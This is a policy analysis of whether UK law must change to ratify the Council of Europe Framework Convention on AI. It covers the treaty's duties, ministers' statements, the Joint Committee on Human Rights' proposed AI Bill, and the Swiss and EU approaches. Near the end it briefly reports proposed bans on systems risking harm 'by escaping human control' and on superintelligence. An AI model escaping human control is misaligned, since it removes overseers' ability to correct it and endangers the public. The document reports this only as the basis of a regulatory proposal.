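# Does the UK need new AI legislation to implement the Council of Europe AI Convention?

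## What the Convention requires and how the UK would ratify it

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (the Convention) is a treaty in which states undertake to keep AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, from design to retirement. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation in Strasbourg with 46 member states. It is separate from the European Union, and the UK remained a member when it left the EU. The Council's Committee of Ministers adopted the Convention on 17 May 2024, and the UK signed it in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature. *UK signs first treaty on AI and human rights*, a briefing from that month by the law firm Hogan Lovells, described it as the world's first binding treaty on AI.

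Signing a treaty signals that a state intends to join it, but the treaty's duties bind the state only once it has ratified and the treaty is in force. The UK has not ratified the Convention, and the debate in Westminster is about how much UK law would have to change if it did. Ministers say that existing human rights law and sector regulators can fulfil most of the duties, while Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights (JCHR) and some outside groups want new statutory duties.

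The Convention is not yet in force. On 23 October 2026, the Dutch government's Treaty Database (*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*) listed 21 signatories and one ratification. The signatories are 15 Council of Europe member states, including the UK, plus the EU, the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay. The EU ratified the Convention on 15 May 2026, as the Council of Europe (2026) confirms. Article 30 requires five ratifications, at least three of them by member states. The EU is not a member state, so at least four more ratifications are needed, including three by member states, and the UK's could be one of them. The Convention will enter into force on the first day of the month following a three-month period after these conditions are met. If they were met in mid-January, it would enter into force on 1 May.

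The UK, France and Norway have not ratified the Convention, and France has not signed in its own name. Some websites are wrong about ratification and entry into force. For example, an August 2025 update to Werner's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (2024) lists all three countries as having ratified and gives 1 November 2025 as the date of entry into force.

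### The duties a state takes on

The Convention (Council of Europe, 2024, Treaty Series No. 225) places its obligations on states. It defines an AI system broadly, as a machine-based system that works out from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Two general duties require a state to keep AI activities consistent with its existing human rights obligations (Article 4) and to try to protect its democratic institutions and public debate from AI that would undermine them (Article 5).

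Articles 6 to 13 set out principles, which the drafters kept general so that they would fit changing uses of the technology. States must have measures that respect human dignity and individual autonomy (Article 7) and that ensure accountability when AI harms human rights, democracy or the rule of law (Article 9). Article 8 requires transparency and oversight suited to the context and the risk, including the identification of AI-generated content. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024), the treaty's official commentary, suggests labels and watermarks for this. Article 10 applies existing equality and discrimination law to AI and adds a commitment to measures "aimed at overcoming inequalities". Article 11 covers privacy and personal data. The wording on reliability and innovation is softer. States promote reliable systems "as appropriate" (Article 12), and Article 13 only calls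 on them to allow supervised test environments, known as regulatory sandboxes.

Article 14 requires a state to offer accessible and effective remedies for human rights violations that result from AI, so far as its international obligations already require remedies. The state must also have measures to ensure that organisations document any AI system that could significantly affect human rights, that affected people get enough information to contest a decision, and that they can complain to a competent authority. For example, a claimant who loses a welfare payment after software flags the claim as suspicious would need to know that the software played a part, and roughly what it took into account, before she could challenge the result. Article 15 adds procedural safeguards, such as human review of the decision, and notice to people that they are dealing with a machine. According to the Explanatory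 Report, a chatbot on a government website would probably trigger the duty to give notice.

Several qualifying words narrow these duties. The information duties apply only where a system may "significantly" affect human rights, and the right to contest covers only decisions that the system made or "substantially informed". Each state judges for itself when a case meets these thresholds. Stoyanova (2025), a law scholar at Lund University, objects in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that human rights law generally has no such thresholds. She argues that a person whose right is engaged is owed a remedy whether the interference is large or small, and that severity affects only how robust the procedure must be. She also notes that states need only "seek to ensure" notice, and only "as appropriate for the context". This weakens the other protections, because a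 person who never learns that an AI system was involved has little reason to ask for the documents or to complain.

Article 16, the most detailed provision, obliges states to have measures for identifying, assessing, preventing and mitigating the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Those measures must take account of the severity and probability of harm, and must continue throughout the system's life, with monitoring and written records. Where appropriate, they must include consultation with the people whose rights are at stake, and testing before first use and again after significant changes. A state may do part of this work itself by sorting systems into risk categories, or leave the assessments to the organisations that build and run the systems.

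The same article contains the Convention's only provision on prohibitions. A state must assess the need for a moratorium, a ban or some other measure for uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It has to make this assessment, but it decides which uses are incompatible and whether a ban or something milder is the right response. Stoyanova shows from the published versions that the first drafts went further by defining levels of risk, the highest of which led to bans. The negotiators removed those levels early on, for reasons that remain confidential. She does not conclude that this makes the treaty weaker than a law with fixed risk categories, because such categories come with exceptions that can let systems avoid the rules.

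Articles 23 to 26 deal with supervision. The states that join will meet in a Conference of the Parties. Each must report to it within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on what it has done about public and private uses of AI. They must also co-operate and share information about risks. The Conference can recommend how to interpret the treaty, but its recommendations are not binding. There is no court to hear complaints, and states settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. A state that fell short would face questions and criticism from the other parties, but no fine or judgment.

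Article 26 requires each state to set up or designate at least one domestic mechanism to oversee compliance. The overseers must act independently and impartially, and have the powers, expertise and resources that the task needs. This is among the firmest demands in the Convention, because the words "as appropriate" do not qualify it. Existing bodies can qualify as overseers, and Hogan Lovells suggested in 2024 that the UK might consider bodies such as the Equality and Human Rights Commission sufficient. The Explanatory Report also allows oversight functions inside government bodies, provided that they are separate enough from the people they oversee. However, the overseers check compliance with the obligations "as given effect by the Parties", so a state that does less to implement the treaty also gives its regulators less to enforce.

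### What "adopt or maintain" allows

Most of these articles use the formula from Article 1, under which each state shall "adopt or maintain appropriate legislative, administrative or other measures". A state can therefore meet a duty with a new measure or an existing one, and according to the Explanatory Report the two may be "equally sufficient". The measures need not be statutes. The report's list of acceptable means includes guidance, circulars, court decisions, industry agreements and internal procedures, some of which have no legal force. General laws that apply whatever the technology, such as data protection and discrimination law, also count.

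This wording lets a state choose the form of its measures, so no article obliges it to pass an AI Act. Under the same commentary, however, a state relying on the word "maintain" should first assess the risks in each context and then decide whether its existing measures are adequate. Article 4 also requires it to review its human rights framework and make sure that it is "sufficient and effective to respond to the evolving artificial intelligence landscape". Listing existing laws would not be enough; the government would also need to check how they work when an AI system makes or shapes a decision.

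Stoyanova notes that the commentary is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty, though it may help readers understand the provisions, and lawyers can use it as a supplementary aid under the ordinary rules for interpreting treaties. She also finds it confused about the duty to protect human rights, which it describes as an "obligation of result", meaning that states may choose their methods so long as the outcome complies. If the required result is the absence of harm, no state could comply, since harm happens all the time. In human rights law, breach depends on whether the state knew or ought to have known of the risk, whether it could have prevented the harm, and whether it was reasonable to expect it to act. Neither an unjust decision by an AI system in the UK nor the existence of a relevant statute would therefore be enough to settle whether the UK was in breach.

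The Convention is meant to make existing human rights effective when AI is involved, not to create new ones. This supports the case for relying on existing law, because a state with a developed human rights system already has many of the laws and institutions it needs. But these may not cover AI, and the Convention's specific duties on documentation, risk management and oversight are still legally binding.

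### Public bodies, private companies and exclusions

Article 3 of the Convention sets separate rules for public and private uses of AI. States must apply the Convention in full to AI activities by public authorities and by private actors working on their behalf. This includes a company that runs a screening tool for a local council under contract.

For everyone else in the private sector, a state must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the Convention's purpose. It can either apply the treaty's principles and obligations (Chapters II to VI) to private companies or take "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and may amend the declaration later. Norway has declared that it will apply the Convention's obligations to private actors, and the EU has declared that it will do so through its AI Act. Ukraine has opted for other measures. The Treaty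 Database lists no declaration from the UK, so the UK would have to make one when it ratifies.

The second option sets few requirements for legal form. The Explanatory Report accepts administrative and even voluntary measures, and says that additional legislation is not necessarily required. It adds, however, that addressing a risk means more than acknowledging it, and that the drafters expect states which choose this option to develop their approach over time. Stoyanova doubts that anyone can draw a clear line between the two options. She reads the article as placing a positive obligation on states to regulate private actors, much as the European Convention on Human Rights already does. Early drafts covered public and private actors directly and gave individuals specific rights, including a right to human review. A July 2023 draft dropped both features, and later versions did not restore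 them.

Some activities fall outside the treaty altogether or in part:

- **National security.** A state need not apply the Convention to AI activities that protect its national security interests, though these must still comply with international human rights law. Ordinary policing stays within scope, and so do dual-use systems so far as they serve other purposes.
- **Defence.** Matters of national defence are outside the Convention, as they are outside the Council of Europe's remit generally.
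- **Research and development.** Work on systems not yet available for use is exempt, unless the testing could itself interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Once a system is released, its design and development should in principle comply as well.

The UK could not add to this list by opting out of individual articles, because it is not a federal state and the Convention's only permitted reservation is for federal states.

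### From signature to ratification

Ratifying the Convention would bind the UK towards the other parties but would not itself change UK law. A speech on the UK Supreme Court's website (2017) explains this by quoting the court's judgment in *Miller*, a case about leaving the EU, which said that international and domestic law "operate in independent spheres". Lawyers call this the dualist theory. Ministers make treaties, but only Parliament can turn them into domestic law, so nobody could sue a government department in a UK court simply for breaching the Convention. The Convention might still have some indirect influence, because the European Court of Human Rights often draws on other Council of Europe treaties when it interprets the European Convention on Human Rights. Stoyanova expects the AI principles to help shape human rights standards in this way.

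The *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010* sets out Parliament's role in ratifying treaties, putting a custom dating from 1924 into law. A minister lays the treaty before both Houses with a memorandum explaining its provisions and the reasons for ratifying. The government may ratify if neither House votes against it within 21 sitting days. If only the Lords vote against ratification, ministers need only explain why they want to go ahead. If the Commons votes against it, ministers must give their reasons and wait another 21 sitting days, and the Commons can extend the delay repeatedly by voting against it again. In exceptional cases a minister may bypass the procedure, unless either House has already voted against the treaty.

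UK Parliament's *Scrutiny of international agreements*, a guide to procedure, says the government has no duty to find time for a debate or a vote within the 21 days. It also says that where a treaty requires changes to UK law, the Foreign Office normally has them in place before ratification, though "this is not always the case". Ministers can depart from this practice. If they follow it, they can ratify as soon as the 21 days are up if they conclude that existing law already satisfies the Convention, but would normally wait for a bill if they find a gap that only a statute can fill.

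That judgment also affects how much say Parliament has. Both Houses can debate and amend a bill, whereas a treaty that needs no bill gets only the 21-day procedure. Wired-Gov's *Treaty scrutiny in Westminster* (2025) reports that the Lords International Agreements Committee concluded in September 2025 that this procedure is "weak and insufficient". Governments have replied to such criticism that treaties have no domestic effect unless Parliament implements them, but the committee rejected that argument, according to the Hansard Society's *Treaty scrutiny addressing the accountability gap*. The argument is weakest for a treaty that ministers plan to carry out through existing law, because Parliament would then have nothing to implement.

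### Three questions about the need for a statute

To ask whether the UK "needs" new AI legislation is to ask at least three things, and they can have different answers.

The Convention's wording does not require a new statute. States may use existing law and, for many duties, measures that are not law.

*Would existing UK law leave the UK in breach after ratification?* Answering this requires more than reading the treaty. For each duty, we need to identify the UK rule or body that is supposed to meet it and check whether it works for AI. A gap could make legislation unavoidable even though no article demands it. For example, guidance cannot give a regulator a new power to compel a company to hand over documents. If Article 26 calls for such a power and no suitable body has it, Parliament would have to legislate.

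Whether the UK should pass a new AI statute is a separate question from whether the Convention requires one. The Convention sets a minimum, and Article 22 lets states give wider protection. Someone might accept that the UK could lawfully ratify under existing law and still want an AI Act, because scattered rules are hard to use or because companies' voluntary promises seem too easy to break. Much of the case for new duties on private companies probably rests on reasons like these, since Article 3 gives the UK so much choice over how to address private companies' use of AI.

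## The government's case that existing law is largely enough

Ministers have set out their case mostly in a press release, several short answers in Parliament and one long committee hearing. Since 2024, their promises about what ratification would add have kept shrinking.

### What ministers have said since signing

The Lord Chancellor, Shabana Mahmood, signed the Convention in September 2024. In a press release, *UK signs first international treaty addressing risks of artificial intelligence* (2024), the government promised that after ratification "existing laws and measures will be enhanced". It also committed to working with regulators, the devolved administrations and local authorities to implement the treaty's "new requirements". It did not name any law it planned to change. "Enhanced" could have meant a new statute, better guidance or more money for regulators.

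Less than six weeks later, the technology minister Lord Vallance gave the Lords a narrower account. According to Hansard (2024), he said that the Convention "does not introduce new human rights" and agreed that the UK could implement it without "new red tape". Earl Russell asked him to confirm that the government's promised AI bill would implement the Convention. Vallance replied that the bill was "a different proposition" and would apply only to the few companies at the forefront of AI. Ministers had therefore separated the Convention from their planned AI legislation within weeks of signing it.

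The Ministry of Justice repeated the government's promise to enhance existing law in a report on human rights judgments. The Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones quoted it in a March 2025 debate and asked how the government would amend UK law and what new powers regulators would get (Hansard, *European Convention on Human Rights*, 2025). On 3 February 2026 he asked when the UK would ratify. Lord Leong, answering for the government, gave no date but listed the international bodies it works with (Hansard, *AI Superintelligence Debate*, 2026).

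Kanishka Narayan, then the junior minister for AI, made the fullest version of the case to the Joint Committee on Human Rights on 25 February 2026. He saw "no significant obstacles" to putting the Convention into effect, though he called the work required "pretty extensive" because the treaty's scope is so wide (transcript, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). On 9 March his colleague Baroness Lloyd wrote that the UK would implement it in a "proportionate, innovation-friendly way", using the existing human rights framework and sector-led regulation (answer republished in Parallel Parliament's *Digital Technology*, 2026).

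On 23 June Clement-Jones read the 2024 promise back to Lloyd and asked again for a date. According to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lloyd replied that the Convention "is flexible and does not create new human rights obligations", and that states have broad discretion over how to implement it. She gave no date and did not repeat the word "enhanced".

The government's legal view has been steady since October 2024, but its emphasis has changed. Ministers first said that ratification would strengthen UK law, but by 2026 they were saying that existing arrangements could accommodate it. No minister formally withdrew the earlier promise.

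Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and kept Narayan on. Narayan became Minister of State for AI on 20 July, with the right to attend Cabinet (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, 2026). Narayan (2026) wrote to the chair of the Commons business committee on 23 September that the government was still examining how the regulatory framework should respond and was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Around the same time, he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, 2026).

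In his written statement of 12 October, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) announced more work on cyber defence, testing advanced models and responding to incidents caused by AI agents. Neither the statement nor his September letter mentioned the Convention or human rights. He said the government could not rely solely on AI companies to assess the risks of their own technology. He applied this reasoning to security, but it would also support independent checks for discrimination or unfair decisions.

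The JCHR's report, published in September, called for an AI bill. The government's reply was due by 14 November, but campaigners complained on 1 December, in Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), that none had appeared. Lloyd's answer from June, before the change of prime minister, appears to be the latest ministerial account of how the UK would implement the Convention.

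### The legal argument

Lloyd argued in the March answer that people can already enforce their rights in UK courts under the Human Rights Act, and that the courts have always interpreted those rights flexibly enough to keep up with new technology. Narayan added that the law does not distinguish between technologies, so an organisation has the same legal responsibilities whether it uses AI or an older statistical method such as linear regression. An employer is as liable when its software unlawfully rejects disabled applicants as when its managers do. Since the Convention lets a state "adopt or maintain" measures, ministers conclude that the UK can maintain these laws and have its regulators apply them.

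Ministers are right that the AI Convention does not require an AI statute and creates no new human rights, but some of the duties it places on states are new. For example, the European Convention on Human Rights already guarantees an effective remedy, but it does not specifically require states to have measures for documenting AI systems or managing their risks throughout their lifecycle. Ministers therefore need to show that the UK meets these newer duties as well as protecting the underlying rights.

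The argument also depends on a review that the government had not carried out by February 2026. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan whether anyone had completed an analysis of gaps in AI regulation. He told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that he had not seen a single exercise of that kind. His department had looked for gaps in online safety, found one and acted on it, but he could not say whether regulators elsewhere had done the same. This is awkward for the government because, under Article 4 and its commentary, a state that relies on existing law is expected to check that the law is adequate for AI.

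### Matching the duties to UK law

UK law matches the Convention closely where it already binds the people who use the AI system and lets those affected enforce it. The match is partial where the law covers only some systems or organisations, or where the measure has no legal force. There is no match where ministers have not identified any measure that meets the Convention's requirement.

| Convention duty | UK law or measure | Match | Main limit |
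|---|---|---|---|
| Keep AI consistent with human rights (Article 4) | Human Rights Act 1998; judicial review | Strong for public bodies | Most private companies fall outside both |
| Equality (Article 10) | Equality Act 2010, including the public sector equality duty | Strong | People may not know that software affected them |
| Privacy and personal data (Article 11) | Data protection law; Human Rights Act | Strong | Data protection law covers only personal data |
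| Democratic institutions and debate (Article 5) | Online Safety Act 2023; election law | Partial | Much misleading AI content is lawful |
| Transparency (Article 8) | Public-sector transparency records; data protection notices | Partial | The records are policy, not statute; no general duty to label AI content |
| Documentation, information and complaints (Article 14) | Data protection law; courts and tribunals | Partial | No general duty to document AI systems |
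| Human review and notice (Article 15) | Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Partial | The safeguards cover only solely automated decisions |
| Risk management (Article 16) | Data protection, equality and online safety assessments | Partial | No assessment covers all human rights |
| Assessing the need for bans (Article 16) | Ministers have named no such assessment | Missing | A few narrow criminal offences only |
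| Independent oversight (Article 26) | Existing regulators | Partial | Powers differ, and no regulator covers the whole field |
| Private-sector declaration (Article 3) | Not yet made | Missing | Ministers have not chosen an option |

The Human Rights Act makes it unlawful for a public authority to act incompatibly with the rights in the European Convention on Human Rights, and lets victims sue. The Equality Act bans discrimination by public bodies, employers, landlords and businesses that serve the public. Its public sector equality duty requires public bodies to consider how their policies would affect equality before they act.

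In 2020 the Court of Appeal applied these laws to AI in *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police*. Ed Bridges had challenged the force's use of live facial recognition. The court held that the rules breached the right to private life because they left officers too much discretion over where to use the cameras and whom to put on the watchlist. It also held that the force had breached the equality duty by failing to check whether the software was biased by race or sex. The court reached this result without an AI statute, which is good evidence for the government's case. But the cameras were visible, and Bridges knew that the police were using them.

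People seldom have that knowledge when software works in the background. At the February hearing, Lord Murray raised an algorithm that the Department for Work and Pensions had used to look for benefit fraud, which had produced discriminatory results. He said the government learned of the problem only because outside groups challenged it. Narayan answered that the equality duty applied and that the lesson was to enforce existing standards and contracts properly. Although the duty did apply, it had not led the department to find the problem before outside groups did.

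The Data (Use and Access) Act relaxed the rules for decisions made by software alone. Previously, organisations could make significant decisions this way only in limited circumstances, such as with the person's explicit consent. They now have much more freedom to do so unless they use sensitive data, such as health records. Narayan denied that this removed any rights, saying that people can still learn of the decision, contest it and ask for a human to intervene.

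These safeguards resemble those in Articles 14 and 15, but they cover only decisions made without meaningful human involvement. The Convention's right to contest also extends to decisions that AI "substantially informed". Suppose that software flags a benefit claim as suspicious and a caseworker, after some thought, stops the payment. The British safeguards would probably not apply because a person made the decision. The claimant could still ask for her personal data and appeal to a tribunal, which can look at the decision afresh. But she would have no specific right to learn how the software had influenced the caseworker.

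Narayan also could not say how the safeguards are monitored in practice. He promised to write to the committee and did so on 1 April (Narayan, 2026, *Correspondence from Kanishka Naranyan MP*).

**Judicial review and transparency records.** In judicial review, a court decides whether a public body acted lawfully, fairly and rationally. It can quash a decision based on faulty software, but claimants must normally apply within three months, and English law has no general duty to give reasons that might alert them to the fault. The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard could help, since under it central government departments publish descriptions of the algorithmic tools that significantly influence their decisions about the public. However, the standard is government policy without a statutory basis, and councils and police forces do not have to follow it. Publishing a record also does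 not inform the individual whose case the tool has affected. Parliament could close these gaps by statute, but the Convention also accepts administrative measures, so ministers might close some of them by extending and enforcing the standard.

**Online services.** The Online Safety Act requires platforms and search engines to deal with illegal content and protect children. Narayan conceded that it did not cover a new kind of AI, chatbots that neither connect users with each other nor search the live internet. He considered the gap largely theoretical, but said that the government had sought "permissive powers" in the Crime and Policing Bill to close it. The government therefore accepted that existing law needed a targeted amendment to cover these chatbots. Permissive powers let ministers make new rules without obliging them to, so the chatbots would stay outside the Act until ministers used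 the powers.

### Risk, oversight and private companies

Most of Narayan's concessions were about what happens before an AI system causes harm. Baroness Chakrabarti asked which regulators could block a system from being deployed. He cited data protection law's conditions on automated decisions, but accepted that in most other fields regulators check compliance only after release. She said three regulators had already told the committee that none of them could approve or reject a new AI product.

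The Convention does not require regulators to approve products, so the lack of a licensing system would not in itself breach it. UK law already includes several parts of the risk management that Article 16 requires. Data protection law requires an impact assessment for high-risk uses of personal data, public bodies must consider equality in advance, and online platforms must assess the risk of illegal content. None of these duties requires an organisation to consider all the human rights that an AI system might affect, or to keep doing so as the system changes.

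Narayan pointed mainly to the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models before release by agreement with their developers. He saw no reason to give it statutory powers, because its access to unreleased models was already "unparalleled globally". The Institute is useful for studying dangerous capabilities in the most powerful models, but it does not vet the simpler tools that councils and employers use to rank people. Many of the Convention's duties would apply to those tools.

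Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports that at least 13 regulators have responsibilities for AI and none is dedicated to it. Article 26 permits this arrangement if the regulators have the powers and resources they need. Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that he worried about harmful automation growing faster than regulators' capacity, and mentioned a new fund to help them keep up. He said that within government, each department is responsible for its own AI ethics, while the Government Digital Service sets common standards. He did not know what powers the Service had to enforce them.

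Lord Murray asked Narayan whether the UK's arrangements for redress satisfied the Convention. Narayan was wary of giving an assurance for the whole economy. He listed claims for breach of contract or negligence, complaints to the data protection regulator, reports to online platforms and employment claims, but admitted that some of these routes work much better than others.

The government's position is least settled on private companies. Vallance told the Lords in 2024 that the Convention includes an obligation "to consider" how private-sector activities can be taken into account. That understates Article 3, which obliges states to address the risks from those activities. When Sir Desmond Swayne asked how the government would extend the treaty to private companies, Narayan said that the scope was "still an open question". Chakrabarti pointed out that the Human Rights Act binds only public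 authorities. Narayan replied that equality law covers private bodies, particularly as employers. He could have added that the Equality Act also covers shops, banks and landlords, and that data protection law covers most organisations that handle personal data.

The UK could therefore cite a good deal of existing law if it chose "other appropriate measures" in its private-sector declaration. It would find it much harder to keep a promise to apply the Convention's obligations to private companies in full under existing law, because those companies have no general duty to assess their AI systems for human rights risks. A committee report for PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, urged member states to choose full application when they ratify, but this was only a recommendation.

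### How the EU and Switzerland have approached it

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, before the EU ratified the Convention in May 2026. The Act bans some uses of AI, including, in most circumstances, software that infers employees' emotions at work, and sets detailed duties for systems it classes as high-risk. The EU could therefore promise to apply the Convention to private companies through the Act.

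In one sense the EU also relied on the word "maintain", since it pointed to existing legislation. Its ratification does not prove that other parties need equivalent legislation, and it suggests some flexibility about timing, because the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems did not yet apply when the EU ratified. But it does little to support the claim that general laws and sector regulators are enough, because the EU had much more specific AI law to rely on than the UK has.

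Switzerland is a closer comparison because, like the UK, it is outside the EU, has no general AI act and prefers to regulate by sector. Its government, the Federal Council, decided in February 2025 to ratify the Convention and make the necessary changes to Swiss law, and it signed the treaty the following month. It chose to amend laws sector by sector where possible and to limit general rules to areas central to fundamental rights, such as data protection. It also planned non-binding measures, including industry agreements.

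Switzerland's Federal Council ordered a draft law for public consultation by the end of 2026, covering transparency, data protection, non-discrimination and supervision. The plan supports British ministers on one point, because another government also considers the Convention compatible with sector-led regulation and softer rules for business. However, the Swiss government still concluded that it needed some new legislation. The UK might need less, particularly on discrimination, because Switzerland has no general statute comparable to the Equality Act. Swiss officials had first analysed where their law fell short of the Convention, and Narayan had not seen a similar analysis for the UK.

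## The case for new statutory duties

The Joint Committee on Human Rights (JCHR) made the fullest case for a new AI statute in a report published on 14 September 2026. Its inquiry, opened in July 2025, examined whether existing law was enough to protect human rights in the UK from AI. The committee received over 70 written submissions and held ten oral evidence sessions with academics, campaigners, technology companies, regulators and Narayan. It has twelve members from both Houses: six Labour, three Conservative, two Liberal Democrat and one crossbencher.

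### What the JCHR found

The Joint Committee on Human Rights' main complaint in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) is that the law puts responsibility in the wrong place. The committee says UK laws apply to AI mostly at the point of use, so the organisation that deploys a system answers for it and the company that designed it usually does not. A council that buys a tool may know little about how the developer trained or tested it. The committee found that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to such customers, who often have less power and are worse placed to spot a fault.

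It also found that people often do not know that AI has affected them, and that even the organisation using a system may be unable to explain its results. Witnesses described software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and software that flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. Because one system can process thousands of cases, the same error can harm many people before anyone notices.

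Few people dispute the facts behind these complaints. Narayan had already accepted that most regulators check compliance only after release. He and the committee disagree about whether that calls for a new law, and the Convention does not settle the matter. Article 9, for instance, requires accountability for harm but does not specify how a state should divide it between developers and deployers.

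### The proposed AI Bill

*UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the committee wants an AI Bill that gives full effect to the Convention. The committee is recommending a way to implement the treaty, which does not imply that the treaty requires a single Act. In its announcement of the report, the committee bases its case on gaps in protection and does not mention the Convention. But if Parliament followed the recommendation and placed the treaty's duties on companies, ministers could promise full application in the UK's private-sector declaration, as the EU did.

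The committee would put broad principles in statute and leave the detail to codes of practice, which a regulator can update faster than Parliament can amend an Act. Its report does not include draft clauses. Some of the proposals follow the Convention closely, while others go well beyond it.

| Proposal | What the Bill would do | What the Convention asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tiers | Put heavier duties on higher-risk systems and lighter ones on uses such as shopping | Permits tiers but does not require them |
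| Prohibitions | Ban uses such as subliminal techniques and emotion inference, with the details open to public consultation | The state must assess the need for bans, and may decide against them |
| Prior approval | Require permission before anyone supplies or deploys a high-risk system | No such requirement |
| Due diligence | Make everyone in the supply chain of a high-risk system act to prevent unacceptable risks to human rights | Measures to identify, prevent and mitigate risks throughout a system's life |
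| Transparency | Require organisations to disclose and explain AI that significantly affects people | Notice and information, subject to several qualifications |
| Automated decisions | Strengthen data protection safeguards, so that a token human check would not count | Information and a way to contest decisions that AI made or substantially informed |
| Single regulator | Create a statutory body that can sanction companies and take systems off the market | At least one independent overseer, which can be an existing body |

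The due diligence duty fits the treaty best. A duty that varied with each company's role would fill much of the gap in the UK's existing risk assessments. It would also reach developers, who can often fix a fault more easily than their customers. The committee thought the EU's AI Act might be a useful starting point for defining these duties, though the committee's chair, Alex Sobel, said no country yet has an approach to AI that is fit for purpose.

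The prohibitions go furthest beyond the treaty. Rijo reports that they would cover very powerful systems that risk causing widespread and very serious harm, including by escaping human control. The committee's examples were artificial general intelligence, which matches human abilities across most tasks, and superintelligence, which far exceeds them. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) reported that Sobel was separately about to propose a private member's bill, drafted by the group ControlAI, to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI. Ministers could reject such a ban and still ratify the Convention, provided they had assessed the need for one, though there may be good reasons to adopt it.

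Prior approval is also a policy choice. At a hearing in February, Baroness Chakrabarti compared AI to medicines, another large and useful industry that can do great damage, and said no developed country would go without a medicines regulator, Computer Weekly reported. The comparison supports having a specialist regulator, but is less useful as a model for licensing. A drug company seeks approval for a stated use and supplies trial results for it, whereas a general-purpose AI model can end up in thousands of products its developer never planned. The committee's version partly avoids this problem because only high-risk systems would need approval.

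The committee's most practical argument for a single regulator is that people need one place to raise a concern. Someone who suspects that software treated her unfairly may now have to work out which of a dozen or more regulators is responsible. A central body would help her, but so might a complaints service shared by the existing regulators, and Article 26 allows either.

### The Ada Lovelace Institute

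The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent AI and data research body, made a similar argument before the Convention was finalised. Its July 2023 report, *Regulating AI in the UK*, examined the Conservative government's plan for existing regulators to apply non-statutory principles. The Institute assessed whether regulators covered every important use of AI, whether they had the powers and resources to act, and whether the government was moving fast enough. It found large gaps in coverage. For example, no regulator comprehensively monitored recruitment and employment, and central government departments often had no direct regulator for work such as administering benefits.

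For the same project, the Institute commissioned the law firm AWO to examine how well existing law would protect people in practice. AWO worked through hypothetical cases in employment, mortgage lending and benefits advice. It found that people often had legal rights but would struggle to use them, because they could not find out how a system had treated them, enforcement was weak, or a claim would cost too much. The analysis is out of date, since it predates the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 and the present government. Its method is still useful, because following individual cases through to a remedy shows where a claim would fail, which a list of applicable statutes cannot do.

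The Institute's later work has put more weight on public opinion. In a 2025 survey it ran with the Alan Turing Institute, 72% of respondents said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% two years earlier. In a Lords debate in June 2026, a peer calling for a cross-sector AI bill cited the Institute's descriptions of the government's approach as chronically insufficient and "increasingly out of step with public attitudes" (Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026)).

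These arguments concern AI regulation in general. The 2023 work was published ten months before the Council of Europe adopted the Convention, so it could not have tested UK law against the final text. The criticisms quoted in the Lords concern domestic regulation. Public support for a law is a reason for Parliament to pass one, but it does not affect whether the UK would breach a treaty. AWO's findings are more relevant because Article 14 requires accessible and effective remedies, and a right that people cannot use in practice may not meet that standard. However, this is an inference from AWO's work, and the Institute did not draw that conclusion about the Convention.

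### Campaign groups and regulators

The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), which works on civic freedoms, tied its evidence more directly to the treaty. In *Innovation thrives when rights come first*, it urged the government to speed up ratification and adopt a flexible framework that applies across sectors. According to CADE's *ECNL urges UK to close regulatory gaps on AI*, ECNL also argued that AI systems can entrench bias and undermine civic freedoms without mandatory impact assessments and oversight. ECNL accepted that AI brings benefits, such as accessibility tools, when organisations use proper safeguards.

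Privacy International, a campaign group, recommended, among other things, treating AI like any other technology and expecting it to comply with human rights law, which is almost what Narayan told the committee. But it draws the opposite conclusion about the government's record. In its written evidence, Privacy International (2025) said that in over 30 years it had never seen the UK deploy a technology "with this level of abandon", and that for nearly a decade ministers had missed chances to create legal bases for using AI. On this view, technology-neutral law works only if Parliament has authorised and limited how public bodies use the technology.

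Privacy International also signed a joint letter to the Prime Minister dated 17 November 2026, which Open Rights Group published two weeks later. The ten signatories include the heads of Big Brother Watch and the Public Law Project, and the legal director of JUSTICE, a law reform charity. They asked for a rights-based AI Bill with duties throughout the AI lifecycle, bans on AI uses incompatible with human rights, and an independent regulator.

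They also want the Bill to ratify the Convention, but ministers ratify treaties, so a statute could only implement the Convention or instruct ministers to ratify it. Their demand that the Bill contain no exemptions that would weaken protection would go further than the Convention, which has exemptions of its own.

The regulators were more cautious. Ofcom, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) and the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) gave evidence together on 4 February 2026. They confirmed that their powers over AI apply only to its use and deployment, but stressed that they are technology-neutral, Computer Weekly reported. The hearing was told that a lack of resources was the greatest hurdle. In 2023, the EHRC had already called the previous government's AI plans inadequate to protect human rights and asked for more funding.

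If a regulator has enough legal power but too few staff, it needs money, which ministers can provide without an AI Bill. The shortage still matters for the treaty, because the UK could pass the committee's Bill and still fall short of Article 26 if the new regulator were as under-resourced as the existing ones.

### A rejected job applicant

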